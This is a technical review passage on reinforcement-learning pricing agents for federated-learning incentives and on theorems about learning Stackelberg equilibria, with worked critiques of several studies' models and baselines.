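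The choice of curve matters because it determines how strongly the best payment depends on costs. At the simulated equilibrium, the participants supply 0.82 units in total. The function ln(1 + X) bends only gently in this range, so the server buys much less when data becomes more expensive. The curve fitted to MNIST behaves very differently. It contains ln(1 + 138300·x), where x is the number of images, and the 1 is negligible for any realistic number of images. If the server values data at 10 times this logarithm and the average payment per image is p, then x = τ/p and the value is approximately

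10·ln(138300·τ/p) = 10·ln τ + 10·ln(138300/p)

Costs affect only the last term, which the server cannot change by choosing τ. Its best payment is therefore within 0.0001 of 10 whatever the costs are, if the participants supply at least one image. Higher costs would reduce how much data the server receives, but not how much it should pay. A server in this position would need to know the value of data, but would gain almost nothing from learning the participants' costs.

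This calculation ignores limits on how much data participants hold, and the fitted curve is unreliable outside the measured range. It still shows that the fall in payment from 4.5 to 2.5 depends on the assumed value function and is not a general feature of federated learning.

### Random and greedy pricing

Zhan and colleagues compare their DRL agent with two other methods, one that chooses each payment at random and a greedy one that bases its choice on the best payment from past rounds. Their plot of the server's utility at different costs shows that the DRL agent achieves much higher utility than both.

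The result for random pricing depends heavily on the range of payments, which the paper does not state. In the main two-participant test, payments spread evenly between 0 and 10 would give the server an average utility of 1.06, or 72% of the maximum. Payments between 0 and 20 would give it an average loss of 0.44.

Greedy pricing should do well if it tries a reasonable variety of payments first. Suppose the server tries each whole number from 1 to 10 once, lets the participants settle each time, and then keeps the payment that gave it the highest utility. It would choose 5 and get a utility of 1.47, compared with the maximum of 1.48. This method uses only the server's own utility, which is also the DRL agent's reward. The greedy method in the paper must have explored far less effectively, but the paper does not describe how it explored.

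The paper does not test the even simpler method of calculating the best payment from one settled round, which works if the server knows the value of data. It also omits bandit methods, which balance trying uncertain options against repeating the best one so far. These methods already existed for pricing work when costs are hidden. Singla and Krause (2013), in *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms*, study a buyer with a fixed budget who offers online workers a take-it-or-leave-it price for a task. Their method works as follows:

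1. It divides the possible prices into steps, each a fixed percentage above the last.
2. For each price, it records the share of workers who have accepted and adds an allowance for uncertainty.
3. It offers the next worker the price that it expects to buy the most completed tasks within the budget.
4. It updates its estimates after every answer. A worker who refuses one price would also refuse any lower price, so the method can rule out prices that are too low more quickly.

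Singla and Krause prove that their method's average loss compared with the best fixed price approaches zero as the budget grows. They tested it on simulated costs and on data from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and report 180% more utility than the best earlier method. The method assumes a unit price and workers who arrive one at a time, so it would need changes to handle a shared reward. One simple version would treat each possible total payment as an option and track the average utility it produced.

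A DRL agent might have an advantage over these methods if costs changed over time. It can infer how expensive data has recently been from its record of payments and contributions, so an agent trained on many different groups might adjust to a new one within a few rounds. Zhan and colleagues state that their method can adapt to a changing environment, but they report no run in which costs change partway through. They also do not say whether they used one trained agent for all the costs they tested or trained a new one for each.

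The network's design also limits this kind of adaptation. The server's actor takes 15 inputs with two participants and 55 with ten, so the server cannot keep using the same network unchanged when another participant joins.

Zhan and Guo, two of the 2020 paper's five authors, later helped write *Incentive-driven long-term optimization for edge learning by hierarchical reinforcement mechanism*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues. It criticises existing edge learning mechanisms for concentrating on immediate resource use and guaranteeing neither the performance of the learning algorithm nor its long-term sustainability.

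## Later simulations with learning agents, from 2020 to 2026

In the first learning experiment, the server's best payment was the same in every round. Later studies made the server's task harder by letting network speeds vary, limiting its spending over a whole training run, or having it pay participants for recent data.

### Changing networks and limited budgets

In *An Incentive Mechanism Design for Efficient Edge Learning by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and Zhang (2020) study a server that pays edge computers while network bandwidth varies unpredictably. Bandwidth affects the value of a payment because a synchronous round lasts until the slowest participant has computed and uploaded its update. Suppose participant A needs 40 seconds to compute and 10 to upload, while participant B needs 30 seconds in all. Paying A to double its processor speed shortens the round from 50 seconds to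 30. But if a slower connection raises B's total to 60 seconds, the same payment saves no time.

The best price therefore changes with the network, and a DRL agent learns to set it, balancing training time against payments. Zhan and Zhang tested the agent in experiments using recorded traces and report that it outperformed the baselines. They describe their work as the first to use DRL to design payments for edge learning. A demanding baseline would be a formula that the server recalculates every round from the latest upload times it observed.

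In 2021, Liu and colleagues gave the server a fixed budget for the whole training run. In their system, Chiron, an outer learning agent plans how to spread the budget over the run, and an inner learning agent sets the payments in each round. Their objective combines the model's accuracy with training time and resource use.

Planning across rounds can get the server more value from the same budget. In the two-participant game with a shared reward, a payment of 4.5 buys data worth 5.98 to the server. Suppose the server has 9 to spend over two rounds, gains nothing from unspent money, and measures total value as the sum of the two rounds. If it considers only the current round, it spends all 9 at once and gets data worth 9.69. If it spends 4.5 in each round, it gets data worth 11.96, or 23% more.

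Splitting the budget evenly across rounds like this needs no learning. An outer agent is useful when some rounds matter more than others, as *Carpe Diem* argues the early ones do. An even split would therefore be a good baseline for Chiron.

Liu and colleagues report that, in experiments on three real datasets, Chiron can raise final accuracy by 6.5% and time efficiency by 39% compared with the best existing methods under the same budget. If the older method reached 80% accuracy, a relative gain of 6.5% would raise accuracy to 85.2% and remove 26% of the errors, while a gain of 6.5 percentage points would raise it to 86.5% and remove about a third of them.

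Including accuracy in the objective brings Chiron closer to real federated learning than the first experiment, which calculated rewards from a formula. Collecting experience for the agent also takes more time and computation, because the final accuracy is known only after a complete training run.

*Chiron* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds malicious and lazy participants, and a third level of learning to deal with them. The new version excluded both kinds and achieved 14.96% higher accuracy and 12.66% higher total utility than the best existing methods with the same budget.

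Liu and colleagues point out that most earlier methods assume honest participants. A method that averages in malicious updates will probably do badly however well it sets prices, so part of the gain may come from excluding malicious participants. Giving every method the same filter would show how much the payments contribute.

### Paying for fresh data

*Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that various earlier incentive schemes are unsuitable for highly time-sensitive tasks because they ignore the harm that outdated data does to a model. A common measure of data freshness is the age of information, the time since the data was collected.

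*AoI-guaranteed Incentive Mechanism for Mobile Crowdsensing with Freshness Concerns* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) compares learned payments with calculated ones. Its game is about phone sensing, not federated learning, but has the same structure. A server pays participants to collect data, such as traffic readings, and upload them regularly. Participant n chooses an update frequency xₙ and receives a price p per unit of frequency. The server must keep the average age of each participant's data below a limit. It also limits the total number of updates, because too many would form a queue.

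Participants benefit from sharing data with their friends. If all friendships are equally valuable, a participant's utility is

uₙ = p·xₙ + v·xₙ·F − s·(a·xₙ² + b·xₙ)

where F is the sum of its friends' update frequencies, v is the strength of the social benefit, and s, a and b determine its cost. Its best response is

xₙ = (p + v·F − s·b)/(2·a·s)

so a participant always updates more often when its friends do. Under a shared reward, by contrast, a participant eventually contributes less as the others contribute more.

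Xu and colleagues first calculate the equilibrium when everyone knows the parameters. Their server values each participant's updates at 10·(40·xₙ − 5·xₙ²), and the default costs are s = 6, a = 5 and b = 1. Without social benefits, the best price is about 113, and the server's utility with 100 participants is about 35,300. Their plot, which includes social benefits, shows a best price of 113 and a utility of 36,300. But at that price the participants would together make about 179 updates per unit of time, which exceeds the default limit of 100, so they appear not to have applied the limit in the plot.

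In the second case, nobody knows the parameters, and the server and participants all learn with TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). Each player's actor network outputs one choice, and TD3 adds random noise to keep the player exploring. Two critic networks estimate future reward, and TD3 uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of some actions. The server's agent receives a penalty if the data are too old or there are too many updates.

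The simulation limited learning to ten participants to save computing power, and the server offered them all the same price. Rewards fluctuated most in the first 70 time slots. The final rewards were only slightly below the calculated ones. Two participants with identical utilities and social ties learned to make nearly identical choices, as expected.

Xu and colleagues compared the learning agents with only one other baseline, random pricing. In one setting, a participant earned about 15.6% more with the learning agents than under random prices. They also adapted an auction and a contract scheme from earlier work, but compared these only with the calculated solution, which gave the server 26.4% more utility than the auction and 47.3% more than the contracts.

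The simulation ran for up to 400 time slots with 400 iterations in each, but the server could have found its best price much faster. As long as no participant reaches a limit, each participant's equilibrium choice is a linear function of the price, which makes the server's utility a parabola. The server could locate the peak by trying three different prices and holding each until the participants settle.

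Xu and colleagues took the participants from records of Chicago taxi trips and the friendships between them from a real social network. They assumed the costs and the value of the data, and they did not train a shared model.

### A negative reward in an industrial system

*Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT* applies the idea of freshness to federated learning on industrial devices. Each of 5 to 25 participants chooses an update period θ, the length of a cycle in which it collects data and then stops for a fixed time. The server benefits from large amounts of recent data and quick responses, and its satisfaction first rises and then falls as θ increases.

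The paper's simplified formula for freshness is wrong because it divides by the collection time instead of the whole cycle. With a cycle of 6 time units and 4 units between the end of one collection and the start of the next, the formula gives an average age of 6, while the paper's own counting gives 2. The server's utility and the calculated equilibrium both depend on the incorrect formula.

A more serious problem concerns the payment. A participant's utility is

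u = r·ln(1/θ) − σ/θ

where r is the reward rate that the server chooses for this participant and σ is the participant's cost parameter. The model requires θ to be greater than a·t, where a·t is the fixed time between collections. In the simulation, t is 1 and a is at least 1, so θ is always greater than 1. The logarithm of 1/θ is then negative, which means that the "reward" is a charge. The participant pays the server and also bears the cost of training.

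The best response is θ = σ/r. At this choice, the participant's utility is

u = −r·(1 + ln θ)

which is positive only if θ is below about 0.37. No permitted update period is that short.

For example, suppose σ = 5, a = 2 and r = 1.84. The participant chooses θ = 2.72, pays the server 1.84 and incurs a further cost of 1.84, so it loses 3.68. If it could refuse, it would stay out and lose nothing. The server collects the most money from this participant at a rate of 1.84, so it would choose that rate even if the data were worthless.

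The model gives participants no option to refuse, so the results provide no evidence that the scheme would attract volunteers. The server's utility is also hard to interpret, since some of it may be money taken from participants. The budget does not resolve this, because it limits the sum of the reward rates and not the sum of the payments.

The sign of the reward also depends on the unit of time. A half-hour period earns a positive reward if θ is measured in hours and a negative one if θ is in minutes. A reward of r·ln(m/θ), where m is the longest permitted period, would avoid both sign problems. Participants would still choose θ = σ/r, but the server would have to pay them, so its best rate and its utility would change.

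The server and the participants learn with multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). As in TD3, each agent's actor outputs a specific action, to which the algorithm adds noise. Each agent stores its experiences and learns from random samples of them rather than only from the latest ones.

A participant's best response depends only on its own reward rate and cost, so participants do not compete and have no reason to observe one another. The server could find a participant's cost, σ, from a single response by multiplying the rate by the chosen period, provided the participant chose its best response and was not at a limit. For example, if the server offers a rate of 1 and the participant chooses a period of 5, σ is 5. The server could then calculate its best rate without learning agents.

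In the paper's printed definition, a participant's agent observes past reward rates but not the current one. Elsewhere in the paper, participants see the server's offer before they choose. If the simulation followed the printed definition, participants had to guess the current offer from earlier ones, and the game was not a leader-follower game in the usual sense.

MADDPG came closest to the calculated equilibrium. Three other learning algorithms, including a multi-agent version of PPO, gave the server slightly less utility. The server's utility peaked at 15 participants, which the paper attributes to a limited budget. The scheme also beat methods that put quality or price first and methods that chose prices or participants at random.

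The paper's abstract reports at least 23.7% higher utility than existing schemes under the same budget, but the results section does not identify the comparison behind this figure. In the paper's MNIST experiment, the trained model's accuracy was similar to or better than that of ordinary federated averaging. But the agents' rewards came from the formulas for data, age and delay, so accuracy did not influence what they learned.

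### More servers and more levels

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Incentive Mechanism for Multi-Task Federated Edge Learning* (Zhao, Pei and colleagues, 2023) models several edge servers that compete for the same devices. Each server sets a payment, and the devices then choose how much training to do. If one server raises its payment, devices may do less work for the others, so the servers have to respond to each other as well as to the devices.

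Zhao and colleagues prove that the game has a unique Stackelberg equilibrium, then use a version of deep deterministic policy gradient with two actors per agent to find it under incomplete information. They report that numerical results support the method. The learned result is easier to check because there is only one equilibrium to compare it with.

Cao and colleagues use formulas for one part of their game and learning for another. The server and the organisations that train the model follow the shared-reward formulas. Each organisation buys its data from 5 to 20 workers, who learn when to take part. The procedure works as follows:

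1. Each organisation tells the server its current cost per unit of data.
2. The server calculates the total payment, and each organisation calculates how much data to supply. An organisation leaves if the answer is not positive.
3. Each remaining organisation looks for the budget that will get its workers to collect this amount. It first tries half the server's total payment. If the workers collect too little, it searches the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half.
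4. It divides the workers' total reward by the amount they collected, which gives a new cost per unit, and the procedure starts again.

Repeating the third step ten times narrows the budget to about a thousandth of the original range. However, the amount a worker collects is random, so an unlucky result can send the search into the wrong half, and it cannot return to the half it discarded.

The workers use asynchronous PPO, which gathers experience from several copies of the simulation at once. Each worker's agent observes how tired all the workers are and how much of the budget remains. The agent decides only whether its worker takes part, because the simulation draws the amount of data at random.

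Two features of the workers' rewards are questionable. Cao and colleagues intend fatigue to increase as a worker collects more data, but under their printed settings the fatigue cost falls from 0.099 for a worker who has collected nothing to 0.0004 for one who has collected a full unit. A minus sign on one constant may be a misprint. Workers in the simulation are also penalized for declining to take part, whereas a real worker who declined would earn nothing, so the agents could learn to accept work at a loss.

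In a test with 20 workers, the rewards levelled off within 1,000 episodes, and asynchronous PPO did slightly better than IMPALA, another algorithm that gathers experience in parallel. The levelling off shows only that the agents had stopped improving. Cao and colleagues conclude that the workers reached an optimal policy, but they had no calculated solution for the workers to compare it with. In a test with four organisations, one left after the first round and the others settled after about ten repetitions of the whole procedure.

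The baselines for the whole system were a fixed price of 10 per unit of data and a random price between 0 and 10. These prices are high, given that another test in the paper starts the organisations' costs at 0.2. The setup from the earlier examples, with four identical organisations and a server that values X units of data at 10·ln(1 + X), shows how much this could matter. The server's utility would be 26.5 at a cost of 0.2 per unit and 0.72 at a cost of 5. At a cost of 10, the server would buy nothing. Almost any method that found a low price would beat a fixed price of 10. A better baseline would be the lowest fixed price at which workers still supplied enough data.

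Cao and colleagues describe neural networks for two sets of images but report no accuracy for them.

### Equilibrium checks, baselines and code

The table compares the first experiment with the three later studies that describe their simulations in most detail.

| Study | Who learns | Number of learning participants | Calculated equilibrium used as a check | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
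| Zhan and colleagues | Server and participants | 2 to 10 | Yes | Random and greedy pricing |
| Xu and colleagues | Server and participants | 10 | Yes | Random pricing |
| *Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT* | Server and participants | 5 to 25 | Yes | Three learning algorithms; quality-first, price-first and random methods |
| Cao and colleagues | Workers only | 5 to 20 per organisation | Not for the workers | One learning algorithm; fixed and random prices |

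All three studies that checked for an equilibrium used games that could already be solved with formulas. Learning would be more useful in games without a formula, such as the one among the workers in Cao and colleagues' study. Researchers could still test for a Nash equilibrium in such games by freezing every agent except one and searching for a choice that earns that agent more.

None of the four studies compares learning with a simple method that estimates costs from a few responses and then applies the formula. Beating random prices is little evidence that DRL is worth the computation it requires. Comparing several learning algorithms, as the industrial study does, helps someone choose among them but doesn't show whether any of them is worth that computation.

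The reported percentages are also hard to compare across studies, because the zero point of a utility is often arbitrary. If one method has a utility of 10 and another has 12.37, the gain is 23.7%. Adding 10 to both utilities reduces the gain to 11.9%, although the difference between them and the resulting decisions stay the same. Gains in accuracy or training time have a clearer meaning, which is an advantage of the Chiron experiments.

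These simulations had at most 25 learning participants, so they resemble a few firms with edge computers more than a large network of phones. Xu and colleagues calculated solutions for up to 300 participants but trained agents for only ten.

Researchers also continue to calculate equilibria without learning agents, as in two papers from 2026, *FEDBUD* and Zhou and colleagues' three-stage game.

The 2021 Chiron paper links to its code. The industrial study and Cao and colleagues' paper do not, though their code would show whether the negative reward and the reversed fatigue cost are printing errors or were used in the simulations.

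## Theorems on when reinforcement learning finds a Stackelberg equilibrium

Theorems can provide another reason to trust learning agents when a game has no equilibrium formula to check them against. The available theorems mostly cover policies stored as tables, not neural networks, but they still help researchers judge how to set up training.

### Why the leader's problem is different

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that taking a given action in a given state always has the same probability of leading to each reward and next state. This assumption fails for a leader whose followers are also learning.

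In the example with unit costs of 1.5 and 4, a payment of 4.5 gives the server a utility of 1.48 once the participants have settled. If they are still adjusting and supply only 0.45 and 0.10 units, the same payment gives the server −0.12, so its agent would learn to avoid that payment even though it is the best one.

### Scoring the leader against settled followers

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, give two conditions for the leader's training:

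1. For every policy the leader tries, the followers reach their best response, or an equilibrium among themselves if there are several.
2. The leader's score for that policy is the reward it earns against that response.

If both conditions hold, the leader's highest-scoring policy and the followers' response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that policy.

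Rewarding the leader while followers are still learning violates the second condition. Suppose one policy earns the leader 1 in every round, while another earns nothing for eight rounds and then 2 per round. Over ten rounds the first earns 10 and the second 4, although the second is better once the followers have settled. Gerstgrasser and Parkes produced this kind of error in a simple two-action game. They add that total reward during the adjustment can itself be a reasonable goal. A server that pays money while participants adjust might prefer that goal, but the result need not be a Stackelberg equilibrium.

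To let reinforcement learning search for the best policy, Gerstgrasser and Parkes put the followers' adaptation inside the leader's training episode:

1. The followers' learning algorithm asks what the leader would do in various situations. The leader's policy answers and receives no reward.
2. The followers fix their best response. They then play the game with the leader, which now receives its normal reward.

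For the leader, the whole episode is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part includes what the followers have learned so far. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can work on such a problem, although their convergence conditions still apply.

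The leader must also behave the same way when answering questions as in real play. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave it a signal that distinguished the two, it learned to promise cooperation and then break the promise. The equivalent in federated learning would be a server that announced one payment while participants were learning and then paid less.

### How learning can fail when followers respond instantly

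Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that two standard methods can fail to find a Stackelberg equilibrium when followers switch to their best response at once, without the questions. One is Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward from each action in each state. The other is policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them.

Their proof uses a repeated game in which each player remembers only the other's last action. Each cell lists the leader's reward first.

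| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

The leader's best policy is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the follower's last action. The follower's best response is to cooperate in every round, so the leader earns 0 each round.

Tit-for-tat works because the leader threatens to defect after the follower defects. But a follower facing tit-for-tat never defects, so the leader never carries out the threat and gets no evidence that it helps. The leader sees defections only while it is using some other policy, and against those policies the follower always defects. Cooperating then earns the leader −2 and defecting earns −3, so the algorithm learns to cooperate after a defection, which removes the threat and leads the follower to defect in every round.

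The question stage solves this problem. The follower queries the leader's policy for its response to a defection, the policy returns "defect", and an episode of cooperation follows. The algorithm can then connect that response with the good result. In the experiments, evolutionary strategies, which score whole policies instead of individual actions, also learned successfully without the question stage.

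A simple pricing game avoids the difficulty if participants see the current payment and care only about the current round, because they then need to know nothing else about the server's policy. The difficulty could return if the server threatened to cut future payments after low contributions and participants planned ahead.

### Noisy rewards and nearly indifferent followers

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, study a learner that can try any pair of leader and follower actions as often as it likes, but sees only noisy rewards and must estimate their averages. They prove that no number of samples is enough for every game. For any algorithm and any sample size, there is a game with two actions per player in which the algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of losing 0.5 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1.

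A small example shows why. Suppose a server can offer a safe contract that always gives it 0.5, or a risky one that gives it 1 if the participant trains and 0 otherwise. Under the risky contract, the participant's average utility from training differs by only 0.001 from its utility if it does not train. The server does better with the risky contract if the participant slightly prefers to train, and with the safe one otherwise.

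If the participant's observed rewards are all 0 or 1, with averages near 0.5, the server needs about two million samples of each option before the difference between the averages is twice its standard error. With far fewer samples, the server is nearly guessing, and a wrong guess lowers its own reward by 0.5. A smaller difference would require even more samples.

Bai and colleagues therefore measure how much the leader could lose if the follower's choice were only approximately optimal:

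gap(ε) = max φ₀(a) − max φ_ε(a)

Here φ₀(a) is the lowest reward that action a can give the leader when the follower chooses an exact best response. φ_ε(a) is the lowest reward when the follower may choose any response whose utility is within ε of its best. If the participant in the example prefers training by 0.001 in utility, the gap is 0.5 for any ε of at least 0.001.

Their algorithm comes within gap(ε) + ε of the best value after roughly A·B/ε² samples, where A and B are the numbers of leader and follower actions. With ten payments, ten contribution levels and ε = 0.01, this is a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

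The gap is zero if the follower's best action always beats its second-best by more than ε. A unique best response without this margin is not enough, since the participant above has one and its gap is not zero.

Continuous contributions never have this margin, because a slightly different amount is always almost as good. But under a shared reward, the nearly optimal amounts are close together and give the server similar value. Suppose the server pays 4.5 and the higher-cost participant stays at 0.22 units. If the lower-cost participant's utility can fall 0.01 below its maximum, it might supply 0.52 units instead of 0.60, and the server would lose 0.40. If its utility can fall only 0.0001 below the maximum, the server loses at most 0.04. The loss therefore disappears as the estimates improve. These figures come from the shared-reward formulas, not from Bai and colleagues, whose main theorem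 covers finite lists of actions.

A unit price with linear costs does produce a jump, because the server's best price of 1.5 leaves the cheaper participant indifferent, and the server buys nothing at any lower price. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a similar example in which the leader chooses its first action with probability p. The leader earns 3 + p when p is below 1/2 and 1 + p when p is above 1/2. Its best commitment is p = 1/2, where it earns 3.5 if the indifferent follower chooses in its favour.

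If the server pays slightly more than 1.5, the participant is no longer indifferent, but the server still has to estimate the participant's cost accurately enough to know that its price exceeds that cost.

### Followers who consider only the current round

The theorem of Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, covers games in which one round affects the next. There is one leader and any number of myopic followers, who maximise their utility in the current round and ignore later ones. The algorithm repeats four steps:

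1. It uses past episodes to estimate how much each combination of choices is worth to the leader, including its effect on later rounds.
2. It adds a bonus to combinations about which it has little information, so that it explores them.
3. It works backwards from the last round and solves the one-round leader-follower game in each state.
4. The players use these solutions for an episode, and the algorithm records what happens.

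Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on the leader's average shortfall per episode. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

Besides myopic followers, the guarantee has four main requirements:

- The algorithm knows every player's reward function. An extension estimates these functions first, through a separate period of exploration.
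- The chances of reaching each next state are a linear function of d known features.
- A central controller directs the leader and all the followers during learning.
- Some method can solve each one-round game. Efficient methods exist for one follower, but the problem is hard in general for two or more.

The first and third requirements are hard to meet when a server pays independent participants whose costs it does not know. The extension for unknown rewards does not help much, because a controller would have to make participants try choices that might be bad for them.

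The main algorithm learns how the state changes. That would help a server with uncertain bandwidth, as in Zhan and Zhang's simulation, but it adds nothing to the basic shared-reward game, where nothing carries over from one round to the next.

Assuming that followers are myopic is harmless if they cannot influence the next state, because they then gain nothing by looking ahead. A server that spends a fixed budget through shared rewards can meet this condition, because its budget falls by τ however the participants divide the reward. Under a unit-price rule, the server's spending depends on the participants' contributions, so they can affect how much money is left for later rounds.

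The bound is also loose for training runs of realistic length. With 25 rounds per episode and ten features, if we set the bound's unspecified constant to 1 and ignore its logarithmic terms, it falls below the largest possible shortfall only after about 156,000 episodes. The algorithm might learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Training followers to convergence after every change in the leader's policy takes a lot of computation. Zeng, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, avoid this by updating the leader and followers in a single loop at different speeds. Their game has one leader and an infinite population of identical followers. The leader's policy changes most slowly, followed by the estimate of the population's behaviour, the followers' policy and the estimates of future reward.

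Zeng and colleagues prove that the leader's policy approaches a stationary point, where, to a first approximation, no small change improves it. This point may be only a local optimum, so it need not be a Stackelberg equilibrium. The guarantee requires "gradient alignment", which roughly means that a change that helps the leader while the followers' behaviour stays fixed must also help it after they respond.

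The shared-reward game does not meet this condition. If contributions stay fixed, paying more lowers the server's utility. But once participants respond, raising the payment from 3 to 4.5 increases the server's utility from 1.35 to 1.48. A server that learned only from the fixed-contribution effect would keep cutting its payment, even when it was already too low.

In three simulated economic games, the leader generally improved faster under Zeng and colleagues' method than under nested training. In the most complex game, where firms managed inventories, PPO agents that all learned simultaneously gave the leader results at least as good as the method's, even though they had no comparable guarantee.

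Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, bound the error after k updates in a game with one leader and one follower. If γ is the weight on a reward one round later, the error in the leader's value estimates is at most

6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ)

The first term of the bound approaches zero with more updates, but the second remains. For the leader, ε limits how much its value can fall if the follower departs from its best response. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, two sets of value estimates can differ by at most 20, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 2/3. Jeong and Lee prove that a suitable ε always exists by choosing a value of at least 20, which makes the second term at least 600. In a pricing game, the server's value comes from the participants' contributions, so there is little reason to expect ε to be small.

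They also point out that the updates can cycle forever without suitable conditions. They describe earlier guarantees as either local, meaning that learning had to start close to a solution, or reliant on strong assumptions such as myopic followers or central coordination.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proves convergence to a unique Stackelberg equilibrium for two policies stored as tables. The follower updates faster than the leader and responds to the leader's actual action. The proof adds a regularisation term to each player's objective, so the result is the equilibrium of a modified game. Zeng and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it needs a large enough bonus for random behaviour by the followers and does not solve the game without that bonus.

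### Nested training and joint updates

The 2020 simulation by Zhan and colleagues used nested training, so the server's agent received its utility only after the participants had settled. If the participants converged each time, both of Gerstgrasser and Parkes's conditions held. The participants' equilibrium is also unique, so each payment led to only one outcome, and the payment that gave the server the highest utility was the Stackelberg payment.

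This supports the design of the training, but none of these theorems guarantees that PPO agents with neural networks converge in either the inner or the outer loop. The server's agent found the payment of 4.5 in an experiment.

Stopping the inner loop early would weaken the argument, particularly if participants kept their old policies between payments. In one of Gerstgrasser and Parkes's tests, a follower that kept its old policy shifted the leader towards the outcome the follower preferred. In the shared-reward game, the starting point would not matter if participants always trained to convergence.

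If the server and participants instead update after the same round, both conditions can fail. Suppose the participants have settled at a payment of 4.5 and the server tries a different payment. The table gives the server's utility before and after the participants adjust.

| Payment | Server's utility before participants adjust | Server's utility after they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.98 | 1.35 |
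| 4.5 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 7 | −1.02 | 1.21 |

A lower payment always looks better at first, before participants respond to it. Letting participants update much faster than the server reduces this error, because they are close to their best response whenever the server evaluates a payment.

Another solution is to train participants in advance. Gerstgrasser and Parkes trained a follower against random leader policies, with a description of the leader's current policy as an input, and froze the follower while the leader learned. In 12 repeated two-action games, this took about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. Similar results had been reported for an earlier method after 1.28 billion steps.

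Federated learning researchers could do the same by training participants' agents on random payments before training the server's agent. The agents in the 2020 simulation already took the current payment as an input, so the change would be small. Gerstgrasser and Parkes checked for an equilibrium by freezing the leader after training and training the follower for another 50 iterations. The follower did not improve, except in the experiments designed to fail.

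### How quickly participants can adjust

Nested training works only if the participants' strategies converge. Under a shared reward, each active participant can calculate the others' previous total contribution from its payment, so all of them might respond to those totals at the same time. The calculation below checks whether this process is stable when N participants have the same unit cost, c. It is derived from the best-response formula, not taken from a published paper.

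1. If the others supply S units, the best response is √(τS/c) − S. Its slope is ½·√(τ/(cS)) − 1.
2. At the equilibrium, S = τ(N − 1)²/(cN²), so the slope is (2 − N)/(2(N − 1)).
3. Suppose everyone is above the equilibrium by a small amount e. Each participant then sees a total that is (N − 1)·e too high, so its next contribution differs from the equilibrium by e·(2 − N)/2.

The deviation is therefore multiplied by (2 − N)/2 in each round:

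| Participants | Multiplier | Small shared deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Disappears almost at once |
| 3 | −0.5 | Halves and changes sign each round |
| 4 | −1 | Shrinks, but very slowly |
| 5 | −1.5 | Grows and changes sign |
| 10 | −4 | Quadruples and changes sign |

With four participants, the multiplier alone does not determine whether small deviations shrink, but they do shrink slowly because of the curvature of the best response. Deviations that cancel out across participants always shrink by more than half each round, so the instability comes from all participants moving in the same direction.

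With ten participants, a unit cost of 2 and a payment of 7.78, the equilibrium contribution is 0.35. If everyone starts at 0.36, which is 3% higher, their contributions over the next three updates are 0.31, 0.51 and 0, so all ten drop out.

This doesn't happen if each participant moves only a small enough fraction h of the way to its best response. The multiplier then becomes 1 − hN/2, and small deviations shrink when h is below 4/N. With ten participants, h must be below 0.4. If h is 0.2, they go from 0.36 to almost exactly 0.35 in one step.

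This agrees with a theorem of Elkind and colleagues, who prove that steps must shrink at least as fast as 1/N to guarantee convergence, even when all participants have equal linear costs. They also prove that learning converges from any starting point when costs are unequal and convex, if everyone contributes at least some positive minimum. That proof uses a much smaller step size, around one ten-millionth, ignoring constants, for ten participants and a minimum of 0.01 on a scale where no rational participant would contribute more than 1.

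A more practical option is to respond to the average of all past rounds instead of only the latest. The average changes less and less as rounds accumulate, and Elkind and colleagues prove that this method also converges when there is a positive minimum contribution.

Participants could also take turns updating. Ghosh and Goldberg prove convergence for any number of participants with equal linear costs when one randomly chosen participant updates at a time. The number of updates needed grows only slightly faster than the number of participants. For two identical participants with convex costs, *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) proves that alternating responses converge extremely quickly.

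The instability calculation assumes that participants switch immediately to their best response. PPO agents usually change more gradually, so the calculation does not contradict the 2020 simulation, in which ten agents converged. But a learning rate that works for two participants may be too high for ten, so researchers who add participants should check the learning rate before blaming the payment rule for unstable results.

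## Participants who look ahead, misreport or contribute nothing

Most of the convergence theorems assume that followers care only about the current round. But if the server uses earlier contributions to set later payments, a participant that expects to stay for many rounds may give up some utility now to influence what the server learns. It may also lie about how much it contributed.

### Imitating another type

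*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from wildlife protection. Rangers can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher attacks one. The poacher is equally likely to be type A, who values a successful raid at 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, or type B, who values a successful raid at 1 in either area. Either type loses 1 if caught.

If the rangers know the poacher is type A, their best plan is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives them 0.5 on average and the poacher 0. If they know the poacher is type B, they divide their time evenly. A type-A poacher can therefore respond to every patrol plan as type B would until the rangers settle on the even split. The poacher then attacks area 1 and gets 1 on average, while the rangers get 0.

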